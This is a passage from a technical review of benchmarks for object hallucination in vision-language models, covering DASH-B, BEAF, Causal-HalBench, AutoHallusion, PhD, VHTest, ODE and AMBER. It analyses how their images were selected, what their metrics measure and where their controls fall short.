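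To see how often the detector had missed the object, the researchers labelled ten images per object from the PaliGemma-3B results with optimised queries. The object was visible in 5.2% of these images, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. The remaining 87% were genuine errors by the model, compared with 52% in their recheck of the same model's POPE errors. The detector's mistakes were concentrated in a few categories. For example, OWLv2 didn't count trucks and vans as cars, and it overlooked plush mice and coloured eggs. Anyone using the clusters to trace mechanisms should still inspect the ones they need, because even if none of the ten labelled images contains the object, up to about a quarter of all the images for that object could.

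Testing only on photographs from standard datasets would have missed many of these failures. Augustin and colleagues took images that fooled PaliGemma-3B and looked for their nearest neighbours in COCO's training set and in Objects365, which has 1.7 million images. In the examples they show, colourful Wellington boots made the model report an apple and baobab trees made it report a sausage, but the nearest photographs in the two datasets didn't cause these errors. Apples are a COCO category, so a dataset can have plenty of labelled apples and still lack the pictures that a model mistakes for apples.

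Rare objects produced more failures than common ones. When objects were grouped by how often they appear in OpenImages, another large photo collection, the models were most vulnerable on those with only about 500 images. The LLaVA-NeXT models showed the same trend even though they weren't trained on OpenImages, but objects that are rare in OpenImages are probably rare in other datasets too.

### DASH-B and failures shared by several models

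An image that fools one VLM often fools others. Augustin and colleagues tested such images on more models, of which Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B were fooled least often. They then built a smaller benchmark, DASH-B, from images that had fooled both of those models and at least one of the original three.

Two people checked that the object was absent from the selected images, which cover 70 objects with 3 to 50 images each. The researchers added an equal number of Flickr photographs that clearly show the objects. This makes 1,341 images of each kind and 2,682 in total, according to the project page. The paper's main text gives 2,642, evidently by mistake. Its appendix also gives the true negative rate (TNR) of Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on DASH-B as 1.0 by design. It should be 0, because both models got every "no" question in the benchmark wrong when it was built.

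The table compares DASH-B with the corrected adversarial split of POPE. The last column is calculated from the published TNR.

| Model | TNR, corrected POPE | TNR, DASH-B | Recall, DASH-B | False positives, DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 77.0% | 95.7% | about 308 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 78.8% | 57.3% | 97.8% | about 573 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 94.3% | 50.3% | 97.8% | about 666 |
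| Ovis2-8B | 92.4% | 44.8% | 98.0% | about 740 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 96.2% | 40.9% | 96.8% | about 793 |

GPT-4o-mini has the highest accuracy of the 18 models on the DASH-B leaderboard, yet it still gives more than twice as many false positives there as Ovis2-8B does on a split of POPE. The other models fail often enough on DASH-B for nearly any tracing study, and people have checked the images involved.

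The four open models rank on DASH-B in almost the reverse of their POPE order. InternVL2.5-26B answers "yes" too readily on POPE but performs best of the four on DASH-B. PaliGemma2-3B rarely says "yes" to an absent object on POPE but does so for most of the DASH-B images. So a general readiness to answer "yes" can't be the main reason for the DASH-B errors. The wording may also matter, because DASH-B uses the question "Can you see a…", and the first PaliGemma's tendency to avoid "yes" appeared mainly with wording from its training.

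TNR does not rise steadily with model size. Within InternVL2.5, it is 47% for the 8-billion version, 57% for 26 billion, 55% for 38 billion and 50% for 78 billion. The three larger models share a much bigger vision encoder than the 8-billion model has, which could explain the initial gain, and enlarging the language model further brought no improvement. But the language model also grows between the first two versions, so the DASH-B scores can't show which change caused the gain. These scores are also less precise than 1,341 questions would suggest, because errors about the same object may be correlated. If that correlation is 0.1, the 95% interval is about ±4.5 percentage points.

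The language model seems to matter. Three LLaVA-NeXT models have the same CLIP encoder but different language models, and their TNRs are 10% with Vicuna, 30% with Mistral and 37% with Llama 3. The researchers used the Vicuna and Mistral versions to find the images, which puts both at a disadvantage against the Llama version. This selection less easily explains the 20-point gap between Vicuna and Mistral, although the Vicuna version may have contributed more of the images.

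LLaVA-OneVision, with only half a billion parameters, has the second-highest TNR on the leaderboard, at 60%. It also misses more of the objects that are present than most models do, with a recall of 90%. Its *d'*, which adjusts for a model's tendency to answer "yes", is about 1.5, compared with 2.2 for InternVL2.5-26B and 2.5 for GPT-4o-mini. A high TNR on DASH-B can therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer "no", as on POPE.

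### Scores for newer models

*FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on DASH, presumably the DASH-B benchmark, as one check on a new training method. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from early 2025, scores 74.6%. The older OmniLMM-12B scores 79.0%, and LLaVA-1.6-7B, another name for LLaVA-NeXT, scores 58.0%. OmniLMM-12B and LLaVA-1.6-7B are practically level on POPE, at 88.0% and 88.2%. The DASH comparison is a little unfair to LLaVA-1.6 because the DASH search used models of that family, but a 21-point gap that does not appear on POPE is still striking.

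Wizwand's *Discriminative Hallucination Detection on DASH* (2026) lists further scores, apparently from the same paper. InternVL-3.5 scores 68.3% with 8 billion parameters and 55.8% with 14 billion. A model that always answered "yes" would score 50%. If the 14-billion model recognises about 97% of the objects that are present, as the InternVL2.5 models do, its TNR would be only about 15%. This estimate is rough because the numbers are second-hand and aren't split into TNR and recall. InternVL2.5-8B had already reached 71.7%, so there is no sign that the newer InternVL generation solved the problem.

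Nobody seems to have published DASH-B scores for models released in 2026. The strongest current models may do much better, and finding failures in one of them would probably require running a new search against it.

Training meant to reduce hallucination also doesn't reliably raise scores on these images. Xiao and colleagues found that OmniLMM-12B dropped from 79.0% to 76.3% after RLAIF-V, which trains on preferences between answers. Their own method trains on questions whose detailed descriptions contain one small mistake. According to Wizwand, it raised InternVL-3.5-8B from 68.3% to 74.5%, but LLaVA-1.6-7B fell from 58.0% to 57.4%.

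### Fine-tuning on the failures

Augustin and colleagues also fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B on the images that had fooled it. For each object, they used 200 images without the object and 400 with it, and held out one cluster from training. The fine-tuned model answered 77.7% of the questions about the held-out clusters correctly, compared with 0% before.

The improvement on held-out clusters suggests that errors about the same object have something in common. If each cluster had a separate cause, training on pictures of bath bombs shouldn't help with other kinds of pictures that make the model report a bathtub. The model may simply have become more reluctant to say "yes", since its recall on ordinary photographs fell from 81.1% to 76.0%, with most of the loss on Objects365, where objects are often small. When real photographs from Objects365 replaced the training examples for that dataset, recall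 rose to 85.1%, but accuracy on the held-out clusters was only 57.6%. Reluctance can't explain higher recall, so at least part of that smaller gain looks like a real improvement in telling the images apart.

The starting score of 0% exaggerates the gain. The search kept only images that the model got wrong, so almost any change to the model or the question would raise its score. Rewording the question, without any training, corrected 26% to 31% of PaliGemma-3B's errors on average, which is a better baseline than 0% for judging the 57.6% and 77.7%.

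On DASH-B, the second version of the fine-tuned model had a TNR of 45.9%, up from 26.4%. Its recall was 90.0%, but it is unclear whether this is a drop, because the appendix gives the original model's recall as 97.7% in one table and 86.4% in another.

### How the selection affects the results

Choosing images because a model fails on them overstates how often it fails. Qwen2-VL-72B gets every "no" question on DASH-B wrong, although it was one of the two most robust models in the transfer tests. The scores of the three models used for the search are also too low for this reason, though the effect is smaller. Even for models that played no part in the selection, a TNR of 45% doesn't mean that the model hallucinates on 55% of ordinary images. Estimating that rate would require asking about absent objects in a random sample of images.

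The selection may also favour models that have little in common with the five used to choose the images. GPT-4o-mini comes from a different developer than any of them, and its lead on DASH-B could partly reflect different weaknesses. InternVL2.5-78B and Ovis2-8B share more with Qwen2-VL-72B, since both use language models from the Qwen family. But the small LLaVA-OneVision also uses a Qwen language model and has a high TNR, so the evidence is mixed. A fairer comparison would repeat the selection with several sets of models and measure how much the ranking changed.

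For tracing mechanisms, the mix of causes matters more than the error rates. DASH's object detector removes pictures that contain a close lookalike of the object, because the detector tends to make the same mistake as the VLM. For example, a picture of a scooter that both models label as a motorcycle would never reach the clusters. POPE's relabelled questions largely involve such lookalikes, so a researcher who relied on DASH alone would miss a kind of error that accounts for about half of strong models' mistakes on POPE's random split.

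DASH-B narrows the range of errors further by requiring several models to fail on the same image. This favours errors with causes that VLMs share, such as words and scenes that often occur together on the web, and drops errors that come from one model's particular training. Augustin and colleagues show images from an anglerfish search that caused hallucinations in Qwen2-VL-72B but not Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, and images from a pipette search that caused them in Llama but not Qwen. The benchmark doesn't include these cases, though someone studying errors peculiar to one of these models would want them.

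Large clusters can also dominate a sample. In the text-query results for "Baumkuchen", one cluster holds 900 of the 3,028 images. Drawing images at random would make that cluster's cause look far more important than the rest, but drawing the same number from each cluster easily avoids this. Each cluster should also go entirely into either the data used to find a cause or the data used to test it. If similar images end up in both, an explanation that fits only bath bombs will appear to hold for bathtubs in general.

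Another problem with training a probe on DASH-B is that the probe may learn where the images came from. The "yes" images come from Flickr and show the object clearly, while the "no" images come from a general web collection and include artwork and product pictures. A picture of bath bombs that makes the model report a bathtub would be better compared with a similar picture that doesn't. The DASH search finds many such pictures when it checks an image's neighbours, but it discards them because the VLM answered correctly. A researcher who runs the published code could keep them and have correctly answered matches for every cluster with almost no extra computation.

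## What do edited and generated images test that photographs cannot?

A researcher can edit one object in an image and leave the rest of the scene unchanged, so a change in the model's answer has few possible causes. A generated image can show a scene that didn't exist when the model's training ended. Both methods also introduce errors, because editing software can leave traces of a removed object and an image generator can add an object that nobody requested.

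### Why matched pairs help with tracing

A matched pair is two images that differ in one object. For example, a model might wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether a photograph of a book on a sofa shows a remote control, then correctly answer "no" to the same question after an editor removes the book.

Suppose the margin between the "yes" and "no" logits is 1.2 with the book and −0.8 without it. The researcher reruns the model on the original photograph, but overwrites one layer's activations at the book's position with those from the edited image. If the margin falls from 1.2 to 0.1, this change removes 55% of the difference between the two runs. That is good evidence that the layer carries information about the book that pushes the model towards reporting a remote.

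A patched vector goes to the same position in the other run. In a matched pair, that position shows the same part of the scene, but in two ordinary photographs of sofas it might show a cushion in one and a window in the other, so patching would work much less well. V-SEAM, the tracing method of Wang and colleagues, copies only the activations at the edited positions. This can miss part of the effect because the vision encoder has already passed some information about the book to neighbouring patches.

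The edit has to remove something other than the object the question asks about. If the photograph had shown a remote and the editor had removed it, the right answer for the original photograph would have been "yes", so there would be no correct "no" to compare with a wrong "yes" after the edit.

### Removing objects: BEAF

Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) built *BEAF* by editing POPE's COCO photographs. They removed every object of one category at a time from 500 originals, producing 1,727 edited images. The benchmark has 26,118 image-question pairs, and the correct answer is "no" for 68% of them.

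For each edit, the segmentation model SAM outlined the objects inside COCO's bounding boxes. The researchers enlarged the outlines slightly, and the inpainting model LaMa filled the area with plausible background. People then checked the results and repaired shadows, blurs and leftover fragments. For example, a cat's tail left at the edge of the filled area would reveal that a cat had been there.

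The metrics compare the answers before and after the edit. For questions about the removed object, the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no", so there are four possible outcomes:

$$\text{TU} = 100\,\frac{n_{\text{yes}\to\text{no}}}{N_{\text{removed}}} \qquad \text{IG} = 100\,\frac{n_{\text{no}\to\text{yes}}}{N_{\text{removed}}}$$

$$\text{SB}_p = 100\,\frac{n_{\text{yes}\to\text{yes}}}{N_{\text{removed}}} \qquad \text{SB}_n = 100\,\frac{n_{\text{no}\to\text{no}}}{N_{\text{removed}}}$$

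TU stands for "true understanding", IG for "ignorance" and SB for "stubbornness". The four add up to 100. A fifth metric, "indecision" (ID), covers questions about all the other objects, where the answer shouldn't change:

$$\text{ID} = 100\,\frac{n_{\text{changed}}}{N_{\text{other}}} \qquad F1 = \frac{2}{\text{TU}^{-1} + (100-\text{ID})^{-1}}$$

This F1 is different from POPE's. Choosing every answer by coin toss would give a TU of 25, an ID of 50 and an F1 of 33.

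| Model | TU | SB_p | SB_n | ID | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra-7B | 52.7 | 31.2 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 67.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.5 | 51.3 | 14.6 | 5.2 | 49.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.6 | 61.3 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 48.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 24.6 | 72.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 38.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 24.3 | 72.0 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 38.6 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 11.1 | 84.4 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 19.9 |

Five of the six models reported the removed object more than half the time. Shikra, whose training included the locations of objects, did best. Moon and colleagues think this training helped, which is plausible, but Shikra also answered "yes" less often than the others.

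On BEAF, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "no" for 38.6% of the removed objects (TU plus SB_n). On POPEv2, which covers objects with black patches, the figure was 49.0%. The errors on BEAF can't be explained by the model guessing what a patch hides, because BEAF's images have no patches. The ten-point gap means little, since the tests use different photographs and objects of different sizes.

A high TU did not correspond to accurate captions. When Moon and colleagues asked the models to describe BEAF's images, 77.0% of Shikra's captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 73.9% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's.

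The changed answers behind the ID score may be more useful for tracing mechanisms than the stubborn ones. BEAF has about 18,700 questions about objects that the edit did not change, and LLaVA-1.5-7B changed its answer on 5.6% of them, or about 1,050. Two thirds of the 18,700 questions are about objects absent from both images. If the changed answers are spread evenly, about 700 of them pair a wrong "yes" with a correct "no" to the same question about nearly the same picture. In one scene, removing a vase or a book corrected most of Shikra's wrong answers. Many of these pairs share an original photograph and question, though, so there are fewer independent cases.

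BEAF also inherits COCO's label errors. If the annotators missed a second chair behind a tennis player, the editing pipeline would have no box for it and would leave it in the image, so a correct "yes" after the edit would count as stubbornness. The people who checked the images may have caught some of these cases, but they were mainly looking for editing faults.

Later papers, such as *Poison as Cure* (2025), use BEAF to test ways of reducing hallucination. Others introduce new paired tests, such as HalluSegBench. According to *CFCamo* (2026), HalluSegBench replaces objects to test whether a model marks the right pixels.

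### Replacing objects: Causal-HalBench

*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models hallucinate objects that usually appear with others in the scene. The researchers made 1,387 edited images by replacing objects in 757 COCO validation photographs. For each object to be replaced, they listed substitutes that seldom appear with another object in the scene. Gemini, Google's VLM, picked the most suitable substitute and described the new scene, and an inpainting model based on FLUX drew it. The researchers then discarded poor images by hand.

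The questions about absent objects name things that often appear with the object that the edit replaced. Their main metric for hallucination is

$$\text{AAC} = \text{Acc}(X_{\text{edited}}, Q_{\text{absent}}) - \text{Acc}(X_{\text{original}}, Q_{\text{absent}})$$

A positive value means the model hallucinates less after the edit. The table gives results for five of the models. The last column is recall for another object that stays in the scene.

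| Model | TNR, original | TNR, edited | AAC | Recall, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 75.2% | 85.4% | 10.2 | 91.0% → 85.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 72.4% | 79.5% | 7.1 | 88.9% → 86.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 78.1% | 80.9% | 2.8 | 89.8% → 86.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 81.1% | 82.2% | 1.1 | 90.9% → 86.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 94.8% | 95.0% | 0.2 | 82.8% → 79.2% |

Each version has 2,774 questions about absent objects, so Kimi-VL's gain of 10.2 points means that at least about 280 wrong answers became correct. That would be enough for a search over all the attention heads of a typical 7-billion-parameter model if the effect is reasonably large. LLaVA-OneVision's gain is only about six questions, but more answers than that may have been corrected, because AAC subtracts the answers that became wrong.

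Most hallucinations remained after the edit. Kimi-VL's false-positive rate fell by about 40%, InternVL2.5's by about 25% and LLaVA-NeXT's by 6%. Some of the remaining errors could be due to wrong labels in COCO.

The cause of the improvement is also hard to identify, because the edit removes a familiar object and adds an unusual one, and either change could make a model less likely to report something typical of the original scene. BEAF's edits are easier to interpret in this respect because they only remove objects. The fall in recall for objects that stay in the scene may be due partly to the broken association, as Xu and colleagues intend, and partly to inpainting damage to those objects.

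Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to these associations, but the results for the five models, all from 2024 or early 2025, don't show a clear trend. Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models on Causal-HalBench or BEAF.

### Inserting objects that don't belong

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AutoHallusion*, edited scenes to conflict with what a model expects. They used three methods:

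- They pasted in an object that doesn't fit, such as a cooking pot in an office.
- They inserted one of two objects that usually go together, such as a coffee maker, and asked about the other, such as coffee beans.
- They removed an object that the rest of the scene strongly suggests, using DALL-E 2 to fill the gap.

The scenes were either DALL-E 3 images, with 200 cases per experiment, or 126 COCO validation photographs. The researchers had about 5,000 cut-out objects to insert into the photographs.

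The reported average success rates, 97.7% on generated scenes and 98.7% on photographs, are the share of images for which a model gave at least one wrong or inconsistent answer, not the share of questions it got wrong. Each image had several questions, some about where objects were. If a model had a 30% chance of getting each question wrong, independently of the others, it would make at least one mistake in ten questions 97% of the time. Some prompts also included text that the model had written earlier about the image, so a mistake in that text could cause another.

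The accuracy on their final benchmark is more informative. The table shows the results for questions about whether an object is present.

| Model | Generated scenes | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V-Turbo | 68.3% | 71.5% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 59.4% | 70.6% |
| miniGPT4 | 56.4% | 67.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Claude 3 | 44.6% | 55.6% |

All five models did better on the edited photographs than on the generated scenes. Familiarity with COCO's images or style could explain this, but the generated scenes may also be more confusing. The two sets also contain different objects and questions. Wu, Guan and colleagues emphasise that models do worse on the photographs overall. This is true for four of the five, but the lower scores come from questions about position.

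Failing to notice a cooking pot in an office isn't an object hallucination. The second and third methods test for hallucination, but the accuracy figures combine all three, so measuring false positives would require separating out the questions about absent objects. A manual check found that 92.6% of the questions and answers in successful cases were evaluated correctly, so a few percent of the apparent errors may be mistakes by the pipeline or the GPT-4V judge.

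### Scenes that contradict common sense: PhD

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) built most of *PhD*, a large benchmark, from COCO photographs. They chose these because models had probably trained on them, and they reasoned that an error on a familiar image is less likely to come from inability to recognise its contents. The "counter-common-sense" part instead uses 750 images generated by DALL-E 3 and Doubao, a Chinese AI service, showing things like trees growing underwater, books in a swimming pool and a car with square wheels.

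Each image has one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", which makes 1,500 questions in total. Only 172 of the images test object recognition. The others test attributes, counting, position or emotion.

PhD's score is the harmonic mean of recall and TNR:

$$\text{PhD Index} = \frac{2 \times \text{recall} \times \text{TNR}}{\text{recall} + \text{TNR}}$$

A model that always answers "yes" scores 0. On object questions, Qwen-VL scored 0.784 with ordinary photographs and 0.675 with the generated images. LLaVA-1.6-13B fell further, from 0.789 to 0.529. The questions also differed, so these drops don't isolate the effect of improbable scenes. Across all five tasks, LLaVA-1.5-7B did better on the generated images (0.534) than on the photographs (0.443).

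The "no" questions only work if the generator leaves out something that normally belongs in the scene. For "books in a swimming pool", the question is whether there is water in the pool. If the generator drew books floating in water, a correct "yes" would count as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues corrected or discarded images that didn't match the description, but an image with water in the pool can still match "books in a swimming pool".

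### Fully generated tests: VHTest and ODE

DASH generates pictures only to search for real ones, whereas VHTest and ODE question the model about the generated pictures themselves.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe VHTest in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They started with pairs of COCO images that one vision encoder, CLIP, represents almost identically and another, DINOv2, represents differently. They wrote 800 questions about these images, and GPT-4V got 204 wrong. GPT-4V then described what might have caused the errors, and DALL-E 3 generated new images from the descriptions. People wrote the questions and answers for the new images and discarded any without a clear answer. VHTest has 1,200 cases, 150 each for existence, shape, colour, orientation, text, size, position and counting. The work took about 300 hours.

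GPT-4V's accuracy on open-ended questions about existence fell from 88% on the COCO images to 43% on the generated ones. Across all eight types, it fell from 74.5% to 38.3%, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 22.9% on the generated images. The researchers designed the generated images to be difficult, while the COCO images only had to confuse CLIP, so the drop doesn't show that new images cause more errors.

A comparison in the same study supports this explanation. The researchers generated ten counting images from descriptions of cases that had fooled GPT-4V and ten from descriptions of cases that hadn't. GPT-4V answered three correctly in the first group and seven in the second. Ten images per group is a very small sample, but LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 also did worse on the first group.

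VHTest has a yes/no version, which is closer to POPE. On its 150 existence questions, GPT-4V scored 62.7% and LLaVA-1.5 64.0%, so GPT-4V's advantage disappears. With so few questions, each score has a 95% interval of about ±8 points. The scores also count both missed and hallucinated objects as errors, without separating them.

Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on 960 VHTest cases raised its average accuracy on held-out open-ended questions from 22.9% to 29.6%. Its accuracy on yes/no existence questions fell from 63.3% to 60.0%, a difference of one question out of 30, and its POPE score also fell slightly. So there is no sign that training on these images reduced object hallucination. *Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) later applied automatic generation to cases from VHTest, POPE and MMVP, and tested seven models, including GPT-4o.

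ODE gives more control over which objects appear together. Tu, Hu and Sang (2024), in *ODE*, took 337 object names from AMBER, a hallucination benchmark with photographs and hand-made labels. They linked the names in a graph, where each link records how often two objects appear together, and drew pairs from it in four ways:

- Standard pairs appear together most often.
- Long-tail pairs appear together moderately often.
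- Random pairs ignore how often the objects appear together.
- Fictional pairs have no recorded appearance together.

The researchers generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev and discarded those where an object detector's confidence in either named object was below 0.65. They kept 808 images and wrote 8,786 questions and caption prompts.

The table shows how often five models correctly rejected absent objects, first on AMBER's photographs and then on two groups of ODE images.

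| Model | AMBER photographs | ODE, standard pairs | ODE, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 71.0% | 55.4% | 69.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 67.4% | 51.7% | 54.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 96.9% | 48.0% | 58.2% |
| CogVLM | 20.9% | 26.2% | 18.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 15.0% | 13.4% | 10.8% |

Random pairs are easier than standard ones for LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which is evidence against unfamiliar combinations being the main cause of hallucination. A familiar pair such as a table and a chair probably suggests other household objects more strongly than a random pair does. CogVLM and mPLUG-Owl show the opposite pattern, but they answer "yes" to most questions about absent objects regardless of the picture.

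The gap looks much larger in ODE's caption scores. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated rises from 7.7% on AMBER to 38.9% on standard pairs. Incomplete labels could explain part of this rise. If a prompt asks for a dog and a frisbee, the generator may also draw a person and a bench. A caption that mentions all four would be accurate, but its CHAIR_i would be 50% if the labels listed only the dog and the frisbee. Tu and colleagues write that their list includes every object in the image, but they describe checking only for the objects in the prompt.

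### Telling an object's effect from an editing artefact

*CrimEdit* (2025) notes that when ordinary inpainting models are used to remove an object from a photograph, they often put random new objects in its place. They may also leave the object's shadow or reflection behind. If the model being tested then reports the removed object, it could be relying on that real evidence rather than inventing the object.

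Large edits are especially risky. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects with Nano Banana 2, a newer image editor, but skips any object that covers more than 30% of the picture. People need to check smaller edits too. Wang and colleagues discarded about 10% of their V-SEAM edits because they had failed or changed something outside the target area.

Moon and colleagues tried to verify their removals by measuring how well CLIP matches the edited area to the object's name. The score fell from 53.7 to 47.9. The size of that fall is hard to judge without the score for ordinary background that never contained the object. Many VLMs use CLIP as their image encoder, so this comparison would help show whether the encoder still detects something in the filled area.

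Recent work on self-driving models separates the possible faults more carefully. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), people rated 100 edited frames from three removal methods, judging separately whether the object was gone, whether its visual effects were gone and whether the rest of the picture was intact. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) shows each image pair with a map of the differences, which would reveal accidental background changes.

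These checks show whether an edit looks right, but a model might react to traces that people can't see. *What Do They See?* (2026), another driving study, uses photorealistic inpainting on the grounds that changes in a model's output then reflect the missing object and not a strange-looking patch. That seems reasonable, but it needs testing. The most direct control is to edit an irrelevant part of the same photograph. Using the margin *M* between the "yes" and "no" logits, the object's effect is

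$$(M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{removed}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{control}}) = M_{\text{control}} - M_{\text{removed}}$$

If removing the book lowers the margin for "remote" by 2.0, and refilling an equally large patch of empty wall lowers it by 0.5, then about 1.5 of the drop is due to the book's removal.

None of the hallucination benchmarks has exactly this control, but some come close. In BEAF, removing one object seldom changes the answers about others (ID scores are 5% to 7%), so general damage to the picture is unlikely to explain why models report removed objects so often. However, ID can't rule out traces of the removed object as the cause, because those would mostly affect questions about that object.

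AutoHallusion has a better control for insertion. Wu, Guan and colleagues also pasted in random objects and objects that fit the scene, and they varied the size. They acknowledge one weakness, that people can easily spot the pasted objects as edits. The table shows how often GPT-4V contradicted the edit at least once when asked whether an object was present.

| Inserted object | Size in a 1,024 × 1,024 image | Cases with a wrong answer |
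|---|---|---|
| Doesn't fit the scene | 200 × 200 | 62.0% |
| Random | 200 × 200 | 50.5% |
| Fits the scene | 200 × 200 | 27.5% |
| Doesn't fit the scene | 100 × 100 | 78.5% |
| Doesn't fit the scene | 400 × 400 | 43.5% |

All the objects have the same kind of pasted edge, so the edge can't explain why GPT-4V fails more than twice as often when the object doesn't fit the scene. The scene clearly matters, but size also has a large effect, and 27.5% of cases fail even when the object fits, so improbable combinations don't explain a good part of the error rate.

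Generated images need a different control, because the whole picture may look unlike a photograph. Huang and colleagues used four generators to make 30 counting images each. GPT-4V's accuracy was 23% on images from DALL-E 3, 27% on Midjourney 6, 43% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 50% on Stable Diffusion XL. These differences are uncertain with so few images, but a score on generated images shouldn't depend on a single generator.

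Tu and colleagues compared ODE images with POPE's COCO photographs and with recent photographs from the internet, choosing similar combinations of objects for all three. They report the results only as a chart, in which models did best on COCO and about equally well on the other two. This is some evidence that an artificial style isn't the main reason for the lower scores on ODE, though the recent photographs could be harder than COCO's for reasons other than being new.

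### Which tests are new to the model?

An edited COCO photograph may still be familiar to a model that trained on the original. BEAF uses POPE's photographs, so comparing the 438 or so in train2017 with the other 62 could show whether familiarity increases a model's stubbornness. Those 62 should account for about 214 of the edited images. For a model like ShareGPT4V, this comparison would probably detect a difference in stubbornness of about ten percentage points. If errors on the same photograph are correlated, the difference would have to be somewhat larger to be detected.

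The table shows which tests use new images and which use new combinations of objects, assuming the model's training ended before the researchers released the images.

| Test | New image | New combination of objects |
|---|---|---|
| BEAF | Only the edited area | Mostly no |
| Causal-HalBench | Only the edited area | Yes |
| AutoHallusion, COCO photographs | Only the edited area | Yes, for objects that don't fit |
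| AutoHallusion, generated scenes | Yes | Yes, for objects that don't fit |
| PhD, counter-common-sense part | Yes | Yes, for most object questions |
| VHTest | Yes | Not by design |
| ODE, standard pairs | Yes | No |
| ODE, random and fictional pairs | Yes | Often |

The images released with VHTest, PhD and ODE have been public long enough that a 2026 model could have trained on them. ODE is easy to renew because its published code can generate new images from the same object pairs, but renewing VHTest would require people to write new questions and answers.

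It is harder to tell whether a combination of objects is new to a model. ODE calls a pair fictional if the two objects never appear together in its source data, which seems to be AMBER. AMBER has only 1,004 photographs, but its 337 objects can form 56,616 pairs, so many ordinary pairs must be missing. A model trained on billions of web images has probably seen many of them. Counting how often two objects appear together in a large web collection such as LAION would be a better way to find rare pairs.

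## Which benchmarks use images from outside COCO, and are those images unseen?

Several object-hallucination benchmarks use photographs from outside COCO, mostly from Open Images, Visual Genome and photo-sharing sites. For most of these benchmarks, a model may still have trained on the photographs. The labels are also often less complete than COCO's, so an apparent hallucination is more likely to be a correct answer about an object that nobody labelled. For models with downloadable weights, using photographs taken after the developers released the weights ensures that the images are unseen.

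### AMBER: COCO's test set and Unsplash

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 1,004 photographs for *AMBER*, a benchmark that covers captions as well as yes/no questions. The photographs came from COCO's 2014 test set and from Unsplash, a site that offers photographs for free use, but they don't say how many came from each. Comparing AMBER's images with the 40,775 in the COCO test set would show how many are from COCO. Until someone does that, AMBER is best described as drawn partly from COCO.

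Wang and colleagues reason that developers don't train on COCO's test images because those images have no public labels. That is a good reason to think developers haven't trained on them with COCO's own captions and boxes, but the images themselves are public. Ramos and colleagues found some of them in LAION, with captions from the web. Web collections probably also contain some of the free photographs from Unsplash, since those appear on many other websites.

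AMBER has 4,924 existence questions, worded like POPE's, and the correct answer to every one is "no". The evidence for these answers is better than in POPE, which infers that an object is absent when it has no label. AMBER's annotators listed everything visible in each photograph, including background such as floors, and then named absent objects that a model might hallucinate.

The correct answer to every AMBER question about existence is "no", so accuracy is the same as TNR, and a model that always answers "no" scores 100%. In 2023, LLaVA scored 4.4%, LLaVA-1.5 71.5%, Qwen-VL 83.5% and GPT-4V 89.6%. In 2025, Augustin and colleagues measured 93.2% for PaliGemma-3B, and 95.4% after fine-tuning it on failures that DASH had found. They consider AMBER's object questions saturated.

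That seems right for comparing strong models, but less so for collecting errors. A score of 93.2% leaves about 335 false positives, whereas a recheck of the same model's POPE errors left only 71 genuine ones. Nobody seems to have rechecked AMBER's labels this way. Even if a third of the 335 were correct or debatable, AMBER would still give a researcher about three times as many failures as POPE. The researcher would have to write matching "yes" questions, but the lists of visible objects make that easy.

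AMBER's photographs are also visually easy. Wang and colleagues picked images with clear content and discarded those too hard to annotate. When they reduced the resolution to 25%, the combined score for captions and questions fell by at most 0.6 points for each of the four models they tested. A model that has trouble with small objects might therefore still do well on AMBER.

AMBER scores from different papers need care. Some papers report F1, which is higher than TNR here because precision is 100% whenever every correct answer is "no":

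$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{TNR}}{1 + \text{TNR}}$$

LLaVA-1.5's TNR of 71.5% therefore corresponds to an F1 of 83.3%. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists an existence score of 83 for the same model, which is almost certainly F1. Fine-tuning the vision encoder raised the score to 93, which corresponds to a TNR of about 87%.

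Running the test differently can affect scores even more. Tu and colleagues, who built ODE, reported that CogVLM rejected 20.9% of absent objects in AMBER's photographs, compared with 73.3% in the original AMBER paper. For MiniGPT-4, they reported 96.9%, compared with 66.7%. Different prompts, or different ways of scoring replies that are neither a plain "yes" nor a plain "no", could explain gaps this large.

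### Tests that use Open Images

MMHal-Bench, HaloQuest and probably NOPE take photographs from Open Images, a public collection of about nine million Flickr photographs with labels and bounding boxes for far more kinds of object than COCO has. All three benchmarks have open-ended questions.

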